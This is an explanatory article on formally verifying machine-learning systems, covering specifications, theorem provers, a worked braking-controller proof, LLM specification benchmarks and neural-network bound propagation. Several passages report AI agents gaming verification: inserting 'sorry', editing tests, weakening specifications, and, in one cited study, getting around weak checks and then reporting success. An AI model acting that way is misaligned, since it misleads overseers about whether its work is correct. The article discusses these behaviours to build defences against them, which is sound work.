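# Building machine-learning systems that can be proved correct: program synthesis, theorem proving and machine programming

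## What it means to prove something about a machine-learning system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer system will and will not do. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers and to the protocols that keep processors' memories consistent. Machine-learning systems are harder to verify because nobody writes down the rules they follow. A training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the system's outputs fit a body of examples, and the rules are implicit in those numbers.

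Attempts to prove things about machine-learning systems draw on program synthesis (constructing programs automatically), automated theorem proving (searching for proofs automatically) and machine programming, a wider term for automating software development by combining learning and reasoning. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verification problem as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, the specification, which states mathematically what the system must or must not do. A verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks Φ, and if the answer is yes, it sometimes gives a certificate, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm the result without repeating the search.

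In a car with a learned braking controller, a neural network reads the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle and sets the brakes. Here S is the network and the code that connects it to the brakes. E contains the physics of the car and some assumptions about the road and the obstacle, and Φ might be that the car never touches the obstacle. Somebody has to write all three as mathematical objects, and a yes answer holds for the real car only as far as S and E describe it correctly.

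### Testing and proof

A test runs the system on one input and compares the result with the right one. Tests are easy to run and exercise the actual system, including the compiler and the chip, but they usually cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives the example of a machine whose circuitry multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor core that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but it would need about 10^22 years to test every pair of the 64-bit integers that ordinary processors now multiply. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a modest input for a neural network, can take 256^1,800,000 different values.

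Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Random testing can still support a weaker claim: if 3,000 situations drawn at random produce no failure, then with 95 percent confidence the failure rate in situations of that kind is below one in a thousand. That is good enough for many products, but at a failure rate of one in a thousand, a controller that sets a car's brakes many times a second could fail within minutes. The estimate also no longer applies once the car drives somewhere the sample did not represent. Larger systems are harder to get right. If a system has N components and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole is correct at roughly p^N. For 1,000 components at 99.9 percent each, that is about 37 percent.

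A proof reaches all the inputs at once by using the internal structure of the program. One of Dijkstra's examples has two statements:

```
dd := dd / 2
if dd ≤ r then r := r − dd
```

The claim is that if 0 ≤ r < dd holds before these statements run, it also holds afterwards. A condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step is called an invariant. Halving dd leaves 0 ≤ r < 2·dd, and two cases then cover all of the infinitely many possible values. If dd ≤ r, then dd ≤ r < 2·dd, and subtracting dd from r restores 0 ≤ r < dd. If dd > r, the program changes nothing further and the condition already holds.

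The argument assumes that halving is exact. If a computer rounds half of an odd number down, then starting from dd = 3 and r = 2, dd becomes 1 and r becomes 1, and 1 < 1 is false. Adding the assumption that dd is even makes the proof valid again. So a proof covers exactly the set of inputs it specifies, and much of the work is choosing the right set.

### Theorem proving, program synthesis and machine programming

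An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can find that slip automatically. It is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data true. To check the two statements above, one asks the solver for whole numbers dd and r that satisfy 0 ≤ r < dd before the statements run but not afterwards. With rounding, the solver returns a pair such as dd = 3 and r = 2. With the extra condition that dd is even, it reports that no such pair exists, which amounts to a proof for every even dd.

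Loops are harder to prove correct because the proof must cover any number of passes. Suppose a program has to find the remainder when a is divided by d. It doubles d until the result, dd, exceeds a, and sets r to a. Then, once for each doubling, it halves dd and subtracts the new dd from r if dd ≤ r. For a = 37 and d = 5, dd starts the loop at 40 and r goes from 37 to 17, 7 and finally 2, which is the remainder. The only pattern of reasoning Dijkstra knew for proving this for all a and d was mathematical induction, which means showing that a condition holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. The condition 0 ≤ r < dd is too weak on its own. The proof also needs r to differ from a by a multiple of d, which makes the final r the remainder, and dd to be d times a power of two, which ensures that dd is even whenever the loop halves it.

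SMT solvers seldom find such strengthened conditions on their own. People or AI systems write them, along with definitions and proofs, in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which is software that mechanically checks that every step of a proof follows.

Program synthesis works in the other direction, from a specification to a program. FlashFill, a feature of Excel, is a commercial example. A user types "Lovelace, A." next to a cell that contains "Ada Lovelace", and the synthesizer searches for a text-editing program that makes this change, then applies it to the rest of the column. *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues, 2018) explains that a single example is often enough because the designers restricted the search to a small special-purpose language and tuned its preferences among candidate programs. The chosen program is still a guess,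 with no guarantee of a sensible result for "Ludwig van Beethoven". If the specification covers all inputs, the synthesizer can pass each candidate to a solver and keep only one for which the solver finds no violation. The paper reports that synthesizers of this kind had already produced and verified the insertion routine for red-black trees, a self-balancing data structure whose cases programmers easily get wrong.

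Gottschlich and colleagues define a machine programming system as one that automates some or all of the work of turning a user's intent into an executable program and then maintaining it. Their worked example is verified lifting, in which a tool infers a mathematical description of what old code computes. The code might be a stencil computation, which updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours. The tool then rewrites the code in a modern language such as Halide, whose compiler can produce fast versions for many kinds of hardware, and uses theorem proving to confirm that the old and new programs give the same results. Because the old program serves as the specification, the new program keeps any mistakes the old one contained.

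### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a proof takes far more computation than checking a finished one. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that no method solves every large instance in reasonable time (Ganesh, Seshia and Jha, *Machine learning and logic*, 2023). A formula with sixty variables has about 10^18 possible combinations of values, but a program can check any one of them by reading through the formula once.

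Proofs are similar. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible moves (which earlier result to apply, which variable to use for the induction) and the proof takes twenty steps. There are then 10^20 sequences to consider. A checker is given one sequence and compares each of its twenty steps with a rule. Checking a very long proof still takes a while, but it requires no guessing.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let an operating system run untrusted code safely. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program must attach a proof that the program obeys the policy. They tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select messages from network traffic, which they wrote by hand in assembly language. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty. Validating them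 took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. The filters then ran without safety checks and were faster than those built with existing safe methods. The operating system did not have to rely on cryptography or on trust in the program's author. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the same method for any host that runs untrusted programs.

A learned system can serve as the untrusted author of a proof. If a language model proposes proof steps and nine out of ten are nonsense, the checker rejects them, and the nonsense wastes only computing time. The guarantee depends on the checker's soundness, which means that whatever it accepts is true, and not on how well the model was trained or whether anyone understands it. The usual way to make soundness believable is to keep the checker small, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent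 Type Theory* (2026) describes the checker in the Lean proof assistant as a kernel of about 5,000 lines of C++ whose only operation is to determine whether a given proof proves a given statement. Kernels occasionally have faults, but 5,000 lines are few enough for people to audit.

Rejected attempts can be useful too. Ganesh and colleagues find the same loop in many combinations of learning and logic, in which a learner makes a guess and a reasoning engine checks it and sends back a correction. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the correction is an input on which the proposed program fails, and the loop repeats until the checker can find no more such inputs.

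*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. Its threat model assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. An agent could insert the Isabelle command `sorry`, which makes the system accept a statement without proof. It could edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or report a success that no check supports. It could also weaken the specification until it became trivial, and the kernel would not catch this because a proof of a trivial statement can still be correct. The project therefore adds a specification to its trusted base only after a human has reviewed it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. It also includes compilers and the small programs that read input files, so it is much larger than the kernel.

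### Rice's theorem

No program can determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from a more general result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If P is a property of what programs compute, rather than of how their text looks, and some programs have P while others lack it, then no algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has P.

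The reason is easiest to see with the remainder program. Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program computes remainders correctly. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that runs A on i, discards the result, and then computes a remainder with the loop described earlier. T computes remainders correctly if A eventually stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. Applying the algorithm to T would therefore determine whether A stops on i. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. Much the same construction works for any other property of this kind.

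Banning infinite loops would not remove the problem. Rice showed that his result still holds when only functions that return a value for every input are allowed. He added that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which correspond roughly to programs whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start. As long as there are infinitely many possible inputs, questions about the full set of outputs remain undecidable in general.

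Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. The theorem also does not apply to finite problems. A trained network of fixed size, run once on numbers of fixed precision, has finitely many possible inputs. In principle they could all be checked, but there are too many, as there were for the multiplier. Most important for anyone who builds systems, the theorem concerns programs supplied without an explanation. A builder can require every program to come with a proof, and an algorithm can always decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement.

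Dijkstra recommended a change of this kind in *On the reliability of programs*. He wanted programmers to find a subclass of programs whose correctness they could justify without excessive reasoning, and to write only programs from that subclass, rather than look for methods of judging arbitrary programs. This policy excludes correct programs for which nobody has found a proof, and for any given proof system there are correct programs that have no proof in it. That is a serious limitation for someone judging other people's software, but it matters less to a builder, who needs only one program that does the job and has a proof, and can choose the design with the proof in mind.

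### The three pillars and the five challenges

Automatic programming was already a goal in the 1950s, when the team that created Fortran hoped that a computer would write its own code without the errors of human coders. The plan to combine learning with automated reasoning took its present shape between 2016 and 2018. Gottschlich and colleagues, a group from Intel Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work into three pillars. Intention means capturing what the user wants from examples, sketches or ordinary language. Invention means discovering an algorithm that achieves it. Adaptation covers later work on the program, such as making it fast on new hardware and repairing bugs. Work on one pillar can hinder another. For example, a lifting tool that discards the variable names in old code helps with adaptation, but it removes clues that other tools need to infer the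 code's purpose.

The picture of invention that Gottschlich and colleagues gave in 2018 is now out of date. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length, and search-based synthesizers had trouble getting beyond a dozen or so lines. The group hoped that learning would narrow the search, as in DeepCoder, where a neural network predicted which components a program was likely to need and a conventional synthesizer did the rest. Learning has since gone much further, and the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* write whole checkers along with their proofs. The problem of intention remains. Gottschlich and colleagues observed that describing a complex task in the detail a machine requires soon amounts to programming. A proof makes that description more important, since it covers only what is in the description.

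Seshia and colleagues started from verification. They first circulated their paper in July 2016, for a workshop on safety and control in AI, and a journal version followed later. It lists five challenges and suggests a response to each:

- Environment modelling. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to allow every conceivable behaviour produces so many false alarms that it is useless. They proposed identifying the assumptions on which the system relies and monitoring them while it runs.
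- Formal specification. It is hard to say what a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" would look like. They proposed specifying the whole car instead, for example by a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the image recogniser without an exact specification of its own.
- Modelling systems that learn. A network has a great many parameters, and it may change as new data arrive. They proposed simpler mathematical stand-ins for the network that existing methods can analyse, and learners that accompany their predictions with explanations.
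- Computational engines. Most verification tools answered yes-or-no questions, while driving involves probabilities and continuous motion, and both testing and training need realistic data. They proposed randomised and quantitative methods.
- Correct-by-construction design. They wanted methods that build a learned component from its specification and that combine proofs at design time with checks at run time.

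Faster provers help with the last three of these but do very little for the first two, because E and Φ are inputs to the proof, and the proof can't show that they are the right ones. This problem is greatest in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", where E has to describe the relevant part of the world.

### What the proof is about

A claim that an AI system is "verified" can mean quite different things, and which one it means matters more than the quality of the proof. For the braking controller, the proof could be about any of four things. It could be about the trained network itself, or about a program that replaces the network and is easier to reason about. It could be about a shield, which is checked code that sits between the unproved network and the brakes and replaces the network's action whenever that action could break the specification. Or it could show that the software running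 the network performs the intended calculation. A convincing case for a real car would need more than one of these proofs, since a theorem about the network is of little use if the code that runs it calculates something else.

| Object of the proof | What the proof guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | For every input in a stated region, the output has a stated property: for example, at every speed and distance in a given range, the network brakes at least so hard | Inputs outside the region, wrong sensor readings, and whether braking that hard is enough to prevent a collision |
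| A program that replaces the network | The program meets its specification for every state that the model of the car and road allows | Any skill of the network that the simpler program lacks, and differences between the model and the real car |
| Checked code around the network | Whatever the network outputs, the command that reaches the brakes keeps to the specification, within the model | Whether the network drives well, how often the shield has to step in, and situations or sensor faults that the model does not contain |
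| The software that trains and runs the network | The machine carries out the calculation that the mathematical description of the network or its training defines | Whether that calculation yields good behaviour: a network can run exactly as defined and still fail to brake |

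## Writing down what the system must do

"The car should not hit things" is too vague to be a specification for a learned braking controller. To make it exact, somebody has to decide what to measure, what the car is able to do and when the condition must hold.

### The braking controller

Let d be the distance in metres from the front bumper to a line just short of a stationary obstacle, and let v be the car's speed in metres per second. The line is short of the obstacle so that a car that stops at d = 0 clearly hasn't touched it. Every T = 0.1 seconds the controller reads d and v and chooses an acceleration, which stays fixed until the next reading. The car can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s² and brake at up to b = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It never reverses, so v is never negative. The safety property is that d never falls below zero.

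That property is too weak to serve as an invariant. A car one metre from the line at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0, but no command will keep it true. The invariant has to leave room to stop. A car that brakes at b takes v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s this is 400/16 = 25 m. The invariant is therefore:

```
d ≥ v²/(2b)
```

Since v²/(2b) is never negative, any car that satisfies the invariant also satisfies d ≥ 0.

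Full braking preserves the invariant. After t seconds of braking, the car has travelled vt − bt²/2 and its speed is v − bt. It now needs (v − bt)²/(2b) metres to stop, which equals v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2. The distance to the line and the stopping distance have both shrunk by vt − bt²/2, so the margin between them stays the same. It also stays the same after the car stops, because the car no longer moves. For example, a car at 20 m/s with 30 m to go has a margin of 5 m. One period later it is moving at 19.2 m/s with 28.04 m to go and needs 23.04 m to stop, so the margin is still 5 m.

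Accelerating uses up the margin. In one period of full acceleration the car travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it still has to be able to stop. The step is safe if d covers both distances:

```
d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)
```

At 20 m/s the car travels 2.01 m during the period and then needs 25.5025 m to stop, so it may accelerate only if d is at least 27.5125 m. The margin shrinks steadily during the period, so if any remains at the end, the invariant held throughout.

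The same formula works for any other command, with that command's acceleration in place of a, as long as the car does not stop within the period. At 20 m/s, holding speed requires 27 m, and full braking requires exactly 25 m, the minimum the invariant allows. At 26 m, the controller has to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder.

The specification for the controller is complete: from every state that satisfies the invariant, it must choose a command that passes this test. Full braking always passes, so a safe choice always exists. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never crosses the line. Software can carry out such proofs. *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018) describes KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University that analyses a control program together with the physical motion it causes. Platzer told Creighton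 that the simplicity that makes a system predictably safe is somewhat at odds with the flexibility that AI needs. The braking specification eases that conflict a little, because it allows a learned controller to choose any command that leaves the car room to stop.

### Properties with no obvious formula

Distance and speed are numbers connected by a formula from physics, but no formula defines a pedestrian in a camera image or a harmful answer from a chatbot. People recognise both by judgement and disagree about borderline cases. Ordinary software has the same problem. In The New York Times' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), the computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu points out that programmers can't always specify what it means for code to be correct. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people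 use an application.

Builders therefore prove something nearby. A common substitute for "recognises pedestrians" is robustness around known inputs. Someone takes an image x0 that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and requires the network to give the same label to every image close to it:

```
for every image x:
  if |x[i] − x0[i]| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,
  then label(x) = label(x0)
```

If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each value can take up to five settings, so a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has up to 5^1,800,000 neighbours. A proof covers all of them, but not a photograph of the same pedestrian from the other side of the road. If the person gave x0 the wrong label, the proof shows that the network gives that wrong label to every neighbour. A tiny ε covers only invisible noise, while a large one includes images that no longer show a pedestrian, for which the network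 should change its answer.

Fairness conditions also replace a broad idea with a comparison. The specification for a network that decides on loans might require that any two applicants whose records differ only in sex receive the same decision. This condition is exact, and a verifier can try to prove it by considering two runs of the network together. But the network could satisfy it and still disadvantage women through another input, such as a history of part-time work. Another possible condition is that men and women have similar approval rates. Proving this requires an assumption about who applies, and if the assumption is wrong, the proof doesn't establish that the actual rates will be similar.

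Another approach, which Seshia and colleagues proposed for cars, is to leave the judgement unspecified and limit what the system can do with it, as the braking specification does. For an AI agent that works on a computer, a builder might require that it never changes files outside one folder and never makes a payment above a fixed amount without a person's approval. Such limits are well suited to proof because software can read file paths and amounts exactly. But they fall far short of ensuring that the system does no harm. An agent confined to one folder can ruin every file in it, and a chatbot with no tools can give dangerous advice.

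### How specifications fail

Even where a formula exists, it can be the wrong one. George, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) present *BRIDGE*, a framework for generating Lean programs along with their specifications and proofs. They warn that a specification can compile and still be too weak, too strong, vacuous or unrelated to the task.

Sorting is the standard example of how a specification can be too weak. A natural first attempt requires only that no element of the output is greater than the next one, but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies this. Also requiring the output to have the same length as the input and to contain every value in it is still not enough, because the program could return 1, 2, 2 for the input 2, 1, 1. The specification must require that the output is in order and that each value occurs in it exactly as often as in the input.

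The braking specification is weak in a different way, because a car that never moves satisfies it. A usable car also needs a progress property, such as getting from rest to 20 m/s within 11 seconds on an empty road. With a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the shortest possible time is 10 seconds.

A vacuous specification has assumptions that can't all be true at once. Suppose one engineer writes braking as a negative acceleration, b = −8, and another adds the assumption b > 0. No value of b satisfies both. The theorem "whenever the assumptions hold, the car stops in time" is then true of every controller, including one that accelerates into the obstacle. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. The mistake is easy to miss because the proof goes through quickly, which looks like success.

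Specifications that are too strong are usually noticed sooner, because the proof fails. For example, no controller can guarantee safety from every state with d ≥ 0, since those states include a car one metre from the line at 20 m/s. To fix a failed proof, someone under pressure, or an AI agent whose goal is a finished proof, can keep adding assumptions until the theorem becomes provable, and the resulting theorem may cover hardly any real situations.

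A proof can also be valid and nontrivial but concern a slightly different problem. Suppose we simplify the braking example by assuming the controller reacts instantly. Then T is zero, the condition for accelerating becomes d ≥ v²/(2b), and a controller that accelerates whenever it has any margin is provably safe. But the real car reacts only every 0.1 seconds. If it is 26 m from the line and travelling at 20 m/s, that controller accelerates. One period later the car has 23.99 m left and needs 25.5025 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it crosses the line at about 4.9 m/s, or nearly 18 km/h.

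George and colleagues describe a related fault, a theorem that stays too close to the implementation. If someone writes the specification by describing what the code does, the code will satisfy it even when the code has bugs.

These problems are older than AI-written proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that verification researchers have long considered errors in specifications potentially as dangerous as errors in code. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had to revise its formal specifications many times before they matched the intended behaviour. The paper is about defects in benchmarks for testing AI theorem provers, where pressure to produce many formal statements makes such mistakes more likely.

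### Checking a specification

A good first step is to try to verify programs known to be wrong. For the braking controller, one bad program always accelerates, another accelerates whenever it has any margin, and a third never moves. The first two should fail the safety property and the third should fail the progress property. If all three pass, the specification is probably vacuous.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent project to try this, in which a system of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code that implements the protocol of the encrypted messaging service Signal. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that the researchers also ran the system on older versions with known flaws, and that it identified the flaws and showed those versions could not be verified.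 This is good evidence that the specifications exclude those flaws, but it can't show that they exclude an attack nobody has thought of.

An SMT solver can test for vacuity by searching for a single state that satisfies every assumption. For the braking controller, it might return d = 30 and v = 20, but with the assumptions of the engineers who disagreed about the sign of b, it would report that no such state exists. It also helps to inspect the returned state, because the assumptions may allow only states with v = 0, in which case the theorem applies only to stationary cars.

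Examples can test a specification in much the same way, using individual results. For the input 2, 1, 1, a sorting specification should accept 1, 1, 2 and reject both the empty list and 1, 2, 2. A specification that accepts a wrong output is too weak, and one that rejects a right output is too strong. Tools can search automatically for cases that reveal these faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points to two that work with the proof assistant Isabelle. Nitpick uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to look for finite counterexamples, and Quickcheck tries random values.

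A second, independent formalisation can catch mistakes that examples miss. Two people write the specification from the same description without seeing each other's work, and a solver then searches for a case where the two versions give different results. Suppose one version leaves out the term aT²/2, the extra distance the car covers because it is speeding up. At 20 m/s, that version allows acceleration from 27.5025 m instead of 27.5125 m. Tests would almost certainly miss a difference of one centimetre, but a solver can return d = 27.51 and v = 20, and the engineers can then work out which version is right. This check will probably miss anything the description itself omits, such as hills, because both versions are likely to omit it too.

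George and colleagues get variety from a single model by prompting it to reason about the same task in several styles, such as contracts, general properties, tests and invalid inputs. This is cheaper than hiring a second engineer, but a model that misreads the task in one style may well misread it in all of them.

Expert review is the main protection against proving the wrong thing altogether, and the work it takes depends on how much there is to read. In the Signal project, agents generated about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. Nobody has to read the proof, because Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The 26,000 lines are about 0.4 percent of the proof's length but about five times as long as the kernel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind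 AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people and agents drafted the specifications together, and during the proof work the agent flagged about one percent of the codebase for human review.

Ordinary testing remains useful after the proof is finished. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent wrote security software and a program verifier called GNATprove checked it. GNATprove could not detect some of the defects, which the researchers resolved by running tests with known correct answers, checking that the software worked with other programs, or having a person review the specifications. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and then reported success.

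Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, has had a similar experience, according to Inc. Russia. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found further faults in the verified code through its own tests. Wilson sells testing, so he benefits from reporting this, but such faults are to be expected when a specification leaves something out.

### How well language models write specifications

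Scoring a specification written by a language model is harder than scoring code, because the grader has to decide whether the specification means the right thing. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, compares the model's specification with a reference specification for the same task. A description of the correct output is sound if it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them. For a sorting task, "the output is sorted" is complete but not sound. The benchmark first uses language-model provers to try to prove each relation. It also has a simpler method that tests soundness with wrong outputs and completeness with right ones. A specification that passes could still be wrong about an output the tests don't include.

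CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, also covers specifications, code and proofs. George and colleagues concluded from the two benchmarks that models could write well-formed specifications, programs and theorems but struggled to make them fit together reliably. Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May 2026 that its coding agent, Aleph, had scored 100 percent on Verina and that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the score. The company gives a single figure for the whole benchmark, so the result does not show how well Aleph writes specifications.

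Newer work has measured specifications separately, and some of the results are poor. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for describing systems with many parts running at once, such as a database spread over several machines. The researchers collected 403 reference specifications from public repositories and gave the models descriptions in ordinary language. Each reference comes with a configuration file that lists the properties to check, and a model checker determines whether they hold by exploring every state the system can reach. The strongest model was correct 16 percent of the time. This rose to 26 percent when the researchers also supplied the expected names, so some of the failures came from mismatched names rather than misunderstanding. Models with open weights reached 1 percent at most. Every model produced valid TLA+ far more often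 than correct TLA+.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications, using four prompting methods. With the best method, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6 percent) passed model checking. No attempts passed with the other three, but tool errors such as missing modules caused those failures, so they don't show that the prompts were worse. Results varied greatly between models. With the best method, one small model, r1:8b, passed on 14 of the 26 specifications, a quarter of all the successes.

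The strongest models do much better at translating single mathematical statements into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as faithful if Lean accepts it and two language models from different families agree that it has the intended meaning. One of those judges, GPT-5.2, graded two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and accepted 83 percent of the statements from each. GPT-5.2's own translations, made in one attempt, reached 21 percent. A further review of the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected from the newer models found real translation errors in only 4, and the judge was probably wrong about the other 50.

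That suggests the newest models rarely mistranslate a short statement, but the measurement has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and its translations were among those reviewed, although the researchers had validated the review method against human labels. The review also covered only rejected statements, so it would have missed any mistranslations the judge accepted. The results are hard to compare with those for TLA+, where the model has to describe a whole system and choose much of its structure.

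Zhang and colleagues also found a reason for caution about the usual remedy of letting a model revise its work until the proof assistant accepts it. When a model worked as an agent with tools, feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in statements that compiled, but nearly half of that increase came from statements that failed the test of meaning. A compiler error points to a fault in the form of a statement, and the model can fix the form while changing what the statement means.

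Existing tests are another source of specifications. A property-based test states a general rule, such as "decoding an encoded message returns the original", and checks it on many generated inputs. Programmers have already written many of these tests, and *FVSpec* (2026) used an AI agent to translate some of them into Lean. The researchers scored how much of each test's structure, including its parameters, types and assertions, survived translation. The average was about 0.67, with a long tail of lower scores. It was almost the same whether or not the agent had also managed to translate the program under test. Structure is only a rough measure of meaning, since a translation could keep every part of a test but reverse an inequality.

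### The case for automating specifications

The argument for using language models despite these results is mostly that they could save labour. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) observe in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* that writing specifications takes specialised expertise and a lot of work, and that people often do it only after most of the software exists. They propose that a language model draft the conditions from written requirements, and that an SMT solver or theorem prover check that the conditions are satisfiable and consistent and send back corrections. They have not measured how well this works. The proposed checks would catch contradictory assumptions, but they would accept "the output is sorted", which is consistent but incomplete as a specification of sorting.

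As proofs take less time and money, writing specifications becomes a larger share of the work. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that verification has fallen behind because AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than a team of people once produced in months. If people have to write every specification by hand, most of that software will never be specified.

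Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that writing a specification will still take expertise and careful thought, but far less time than writing a proof by hand used to. AI agents could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Subtleties might get lost, but he considers that risk manageable. Developers could then stop reading AI-generated code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. If they read only the specification and missed a mistake in it, they would not catch it in the code.

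Some companies already sell this kind of translation. A user of Harmonic's *Aristotle* can describe a property in plain English, and the system writes it as a Lean theorem. Harmonic's example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read a server's memory by requesting a reply longer than the message they had sent. The property "The response is never longer than the request" rules out that attack and is short enough for anyone to check. But a server that never replied would also satisfy it, as would one that sent back the right number of bytes from the wrong part of memory.

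According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, have warned that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. Klein led the verification of seL4, so he knows how much revision a specification can need. The risk is greatest when one model writes everything. If that model assumes that the car's controller reacts instantly, it may write a specification without T, a controller that accelerates at 26 m, and a valid proof that the two agree. Lean will accept the proof. To find the mistake, somebody who knows about the 0.1-second delay has to read the specification or run the controller in a simulation that includes the delay.

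## Proving a property of a trained neural network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that, for every input in a given region, a trained network's output has a given property. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample. It may also run out of time and give no answer. The proof doesn't use the training data, because the weights are now fixed, but how the network was trained greatly affects how hard the proof is to find.

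### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons (short for rectified linear unit). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Take a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

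The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out a range for each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 2. The same holds for the second neuron, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 4, both neurons would have to output 2 at once, but the first does so only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and then the second outputs 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the neurons as if they had separate inputs.

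A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, which is z/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons gives:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The x2 terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The property is still unproved, and there is no counterexample either.

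The remaining error comes from the bend in the ReLU graph. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative, and in either state its output is an exact linear formula. Splitting both neurons into these states gives four cases:

| | Second neuron active | Second neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron active | y = 2·x1, at most 2 | y = x1 + x2, at most 2 |
| First neuron inactive | y = x1 − x2, at most 2 | y = 0 |

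Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The bound is exact, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2. If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, that input would have been a counterexample.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A verifier can avoid listing every case by starting with the easily computed bound of 3 and splitting only the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, y equals the output of the second neuron, which is at most 2, so this half needs no further splitting. If it is active, the line for the second neuron still allows y to reach 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron too and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. This method, called branch and bound, checks three cases here instead of four. It saves far more work on a large network, where one good bound can settle millions of cases.

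For networks with many layers, the bounding step becomes bound propagation. The verifier first finds a range, from l to u, for the sum inside each neuron. If the range doesn't include zero, the neuron is decided: it is always active or always inactive over the whole region, and its output is an exact formula. For an undecided neuron, the verifier uses two straight lines, one above the ReLU graph and one below:

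```
α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),   for any α between 0 and 1
```

The verifier needs the lower line because a later layer may subtract the neuron's output, and the largest value of a difference depends on the smallest value of what is subtracted. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until it has a single linear formula in the network's inputs. It finds the formula's largest value over a box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

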